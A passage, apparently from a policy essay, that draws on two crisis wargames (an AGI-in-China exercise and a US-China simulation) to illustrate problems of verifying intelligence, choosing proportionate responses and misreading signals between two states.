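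The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise about AGI in China, in which players took the roles of American agencies and foreign governments, including China's. The teams struggled to verify their intelligence and to decide what response would be proportionate. These are also A's two main problems at line 2.

*How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door simulation of a crisis between the United States and China that Swaine helped to organise. The American team believed it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. B could misread A's mildest responses in the same way unless the two have discussed beforehand what each response means. They could also rehearse those discussions in a game, but it would have to last longer than two hours to test how officials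 treat the tenth small step in a year.
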